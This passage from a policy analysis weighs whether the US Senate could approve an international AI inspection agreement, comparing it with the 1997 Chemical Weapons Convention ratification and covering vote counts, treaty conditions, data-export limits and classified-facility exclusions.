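The descriptions of the first three bills come from *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026). All four bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build new models.

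The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to an international regime. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says it would make it American policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, but does not mention foreign inspectors. The bill would still matter for inspections because it would create the crime that a criminal search warrant for a secret training run requires. During the bill's pause, nobody could train a system that used 10²⁵ or more computing operations, and some reckless violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

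The dialogue with China is also a long way from inspections. In September the two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments. On November 10, Bessent outlined plans for exchanges on testing models before release and preserving human control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

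Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, an American company could keep an incident to itself, so the United States could not reliably warn China about it.

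### The coalition of 1997 and the one visible now

The midterm elections made it easier to get the necessary Senate votes than it was for the CWC. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

| | CWC in April 1997 | AI inspection agreement in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The President | Sought the Senate's consent | Opposes international regulation of AI |
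| Democratic senators | 45 | 56 from January |
| Republicans needed for 67 votes | 22, and 29 voted yes | 11 |
| Republicans needed for 60 votes | Not applicable | 4 |
| Industry | Large manufacturers endorsed the treaty | Some developers want shared standards, but none is known to endorse foreign inspectors |
| Text | A signed treaty with a date for entry into force | No agreed text |

These figures assume that every Democrat would vote yes, which is far from certain. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that 17 Democratic senators asked Trump in September to seek an AI safety agreement with China and to consider a mutual pause in development. That was well under half of the party's senators, and the report mentions common testing rules but not inspections.

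No Republican senator now backs an international AI agreement the way Richard Lugar and Bob Dole backed the CWC. Ted Cruz, who took part in the stalled domestic talks, said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. He might support American auditors on that basis but still reject foreign ones.

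The CWC restricted trade with nonmembers, which gave chemical manufacturers an incentive to support it that AI companies lack. An AI treaty could similarly bar members from selling advanced chips to nonmembers, but that would put more pressure on other countries than on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips. American developers' reason for supporting the agreement would have to be that it restrained their competitors.

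### What the Senate would probably ask for again

The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website helps show where senators might object. Under its Article X, an international agency could carry out a challenge inspection if a majority of its Executive Council approved. This protects an accused country better than the CWC does, because the accuser has to win the vote. But the host government would have to grant access within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the CWC. Until inspectors got access, officials from the agency or another member could inspect any person or vehicle leaving the site.

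Searching employees has a practical purpose, because one of them could carry a model's weights out on a small drive. An American court would still find it hard to accept foreign officials searching every employee's bag and phone without individual suspicion. Article X also lacks the Chemical Weapons Convention's clause on constitutional obligations, so the United States would have no clear excuse if a judge refused a warrant. The Senate would almost certainly demand such a clause, along with another version of condition 28.

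#### Objections to inspectors

Article X already requires the inspected country and the country that asked for the inspection to approve the team. Senators might also want to ban all Chinese nationals from inspection teams. Forty-four senators voted in 1997 to keep a condition barring inspectors from certain countries, and suspicion of China has since grown. Congress is considering a bill that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and bar remote access to them, according to Lau and colleagues. Senators who support that bill are unlikely to want Chinese inspectors in server halls.

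China would probably exclude American inspectors in return. Opponents of the 1997 condition usually raised the same objection. The agency could instead use inspectors from third countries whom both governments had approved in advance. But few people outside the leading AI companies have trained models at this scale, so the agency might have to train inspectors itself.

#### Data leaving the country

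Senators would probably want a ban on sending data abroad, like the one on sending chemical samples abroad. Taken literally, such a ban would keep inspectors from reporting almost anything to their headquarters, because even a chip count is data.

A narrower rule could keep model weights, source code and training data in the United States but let inspectors examine them on machines inside the facility and send out totals, hashes and conclusions. The United States would have to accept the same rule abroad, so its own experts could not take a suspicious log from a Chinese facility home for analysis. That seems a reasonable trade-off for keeping the weights in the country, provided inspectors can bring testing software that both governments trust.

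#### Penalties for leaks

Condition 16, which provided for halving the U.S. contribution to the OPCW after a leak, also covered a breach involving another government. In that case, the Senate required the President to certify within 270 days that the OPCW had set up a special commission to examine the breach. Otherwise, the United States would withhold half its contribution.

Training a single AI model may cost far more than the $12.5 million at stake then, so a rival government that wanted the weights would willingly accept the penalty. Sanctions on that government and on companies that used the stolen model would be a stronger deterrent, and the 1998 Act already provides a template for them. Keeping inspectors away from the weights would still matter more than any penalty.

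#### Control over later changes

Two less prominent conditions from 1997 would matter more for AI. Condition 6 required the President to submit any amendment to the CWC to the Senate as a treaty. Condition 23 required him to notify the Foreign Relations Committee within 10 days of any proposal to add a chemical to the Schedules, and then to report on its likely effect on American industry.

The Schedules have rarely changed, but an AI agreement would need frequent adjustments as chips and training methods improved. The treaty would soon be out of date if every new threshold needed 67 votes, but letting the international agency set thresholds alone could bring thousands more American companies under inspection without a vote in Congress. Notice and a chance to object, as in condition 23, would be a workable compromise. Article X also lets its council raise the limit of 20 challenge inspections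 a year by majority vote, which senators would probably resist.

### A refusal clause when classified work shares the building

Section 6727, which lets the President refuse any CWC inspection on national security grounds, would be the hardest of the old concessions to carry over to an AI regime. Senators would have a stronger reason to want it for AI than they had in 1998, because the Pentagon buys computing from the same companies that serve hospitals and drug firms. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, covering unclassified, secret and top secret work.

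Suppose a defense agency replaces the hospital group in the Ohio data center and rents the same 3,000 chips for classified work. If the President could exclude the whole building, inspectors would also lose access to the other 17,000 chips, including the 12,000 that the AI developer uses for training. A company could then hide a forbidden training run by finding a small military customer for the same building.

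China could also claim that its companies' data centers are a national security matter. Washington would struggle to dispute this for firms that it says work with China's military. Lau and colleagues note that Tencent and Alibaba are both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

Copying the exclusion in the American agreement with the IAEA would avoid a breach, but it would not suit a training cap that applied equally to every country. As with chemical weapons, each government would also want to exclude the places where a violation was most likely.

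A better clause would exclude the classified work and leave the rest of the building open to inspection. Inspectors could count the chips outside the closed area, check that no fast data link connects it to the rest of the building, and measure the power going in. Or the operator could move classified work to separate buildings, as the large cloud companies already do for some of their most secret government customers.

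This would still leave the excluded chips themselves. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can do roughly 10¹⁵ training operations a second. If 3,000 of them ran at 40 percent of that speed, they would reach the 10²⁵ operations in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in about 96 days:

10²⁵ ÷ (3,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 8.3 million seconds

A modest classified cluster could exceed a cap of that size in a little over three months, and newer chips would do it faster. Governments could agree on a higher cap, limit how many chips each could exclude, or require chips in closed areas to record their total computing without revealing the work. The last option is the most promising, but only if a rival trusts a meter that it may not be able to examine after installation.

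None of these arrangements would satisfy a senator who wanted the President to have an unlimited veto over inspections. Such a veto would probably make the agreement worthless, because a forbidden training run is hard to detect from outside.

### How an agreement could pass

Trump may be better placed than a Democratic President to win Republican votes for inspections. Ronald Reagan spent years attacking Soviet treaty violations before he negotiated the INF Treaty, which the Senate approved 93 to 5. Trump met Xi three times in 2026 and decides much of his China policy himself. If he came to see an agreement as his own achievement, he could conceivably win over 11 Republican senators, and 4 would be quite a low number to need.

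Public opinion would help. A September AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to WPXI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Republicans are sponsoring some of the domestic bills, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus.

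The companies also have a reason to want other countries inspected. Altman and Brockman have complained that careful developers may fall behind. They could fall behind Chinese competitors as well as American ones, and an American law cannot bind a company in Shenzhen. A company that had already let evaluators into its offices might accept international inspectors if its rivals had to accept them too. Supporters could add that the chemical inspections cost much less than opponents had predicted.

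A stalled agreement can also recover quickly. The Senate approved the CWC only seven months after the Clinton administration withdrew it from consideration. A serious AI accident could change minds at least as fast, and Congress could use the 1998 Act as a model for the domestic statute.

### Why an agreement is unlikely for now

Congress cannot negotiate an agreement that the President does not want. It can declare a policy, as Sanders and Casar propose, but Trump could veto the bill or ignore the policy. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Even after an override, nobody could force him to sign an agreement with Xi.

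Congress also hasn't settled the easier domestic questions. WPXI found no clear consensus on which safety proposals could reach a final bill, or on whether federal rules should replace state ones. Senators could not agree on American auditors in September, so they are unlikely to accept foreign ones soon. The sponsors' bill to ban superintelligence "faces long odds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), though that report predates the Democratic victories in November.

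Rivalry with China makes an agreement harder to reach. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested in VOA's report that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States has an advantage in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither country then has much wish to accept a cap, since the United States is ahead and a cap would keep China in second place. Both governments might still want one if they came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other, but neither has acted as though it does.

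The case against is stronger at the moment, mainly because of the President's position and the lack of any text to vote on, and less because of the vote count. If Trump or a successor negotiated an inspection agreement, a congressional-executive agreement would be the easier route, since it needs fewer Republican senators and could create the inspection powers in the same bill. Opponents would cite condition 25 and insist on a treaty. Some supporters might also prefer a treaty, because the next Congress would find it harder to disown an agreement approved by 67 senators.
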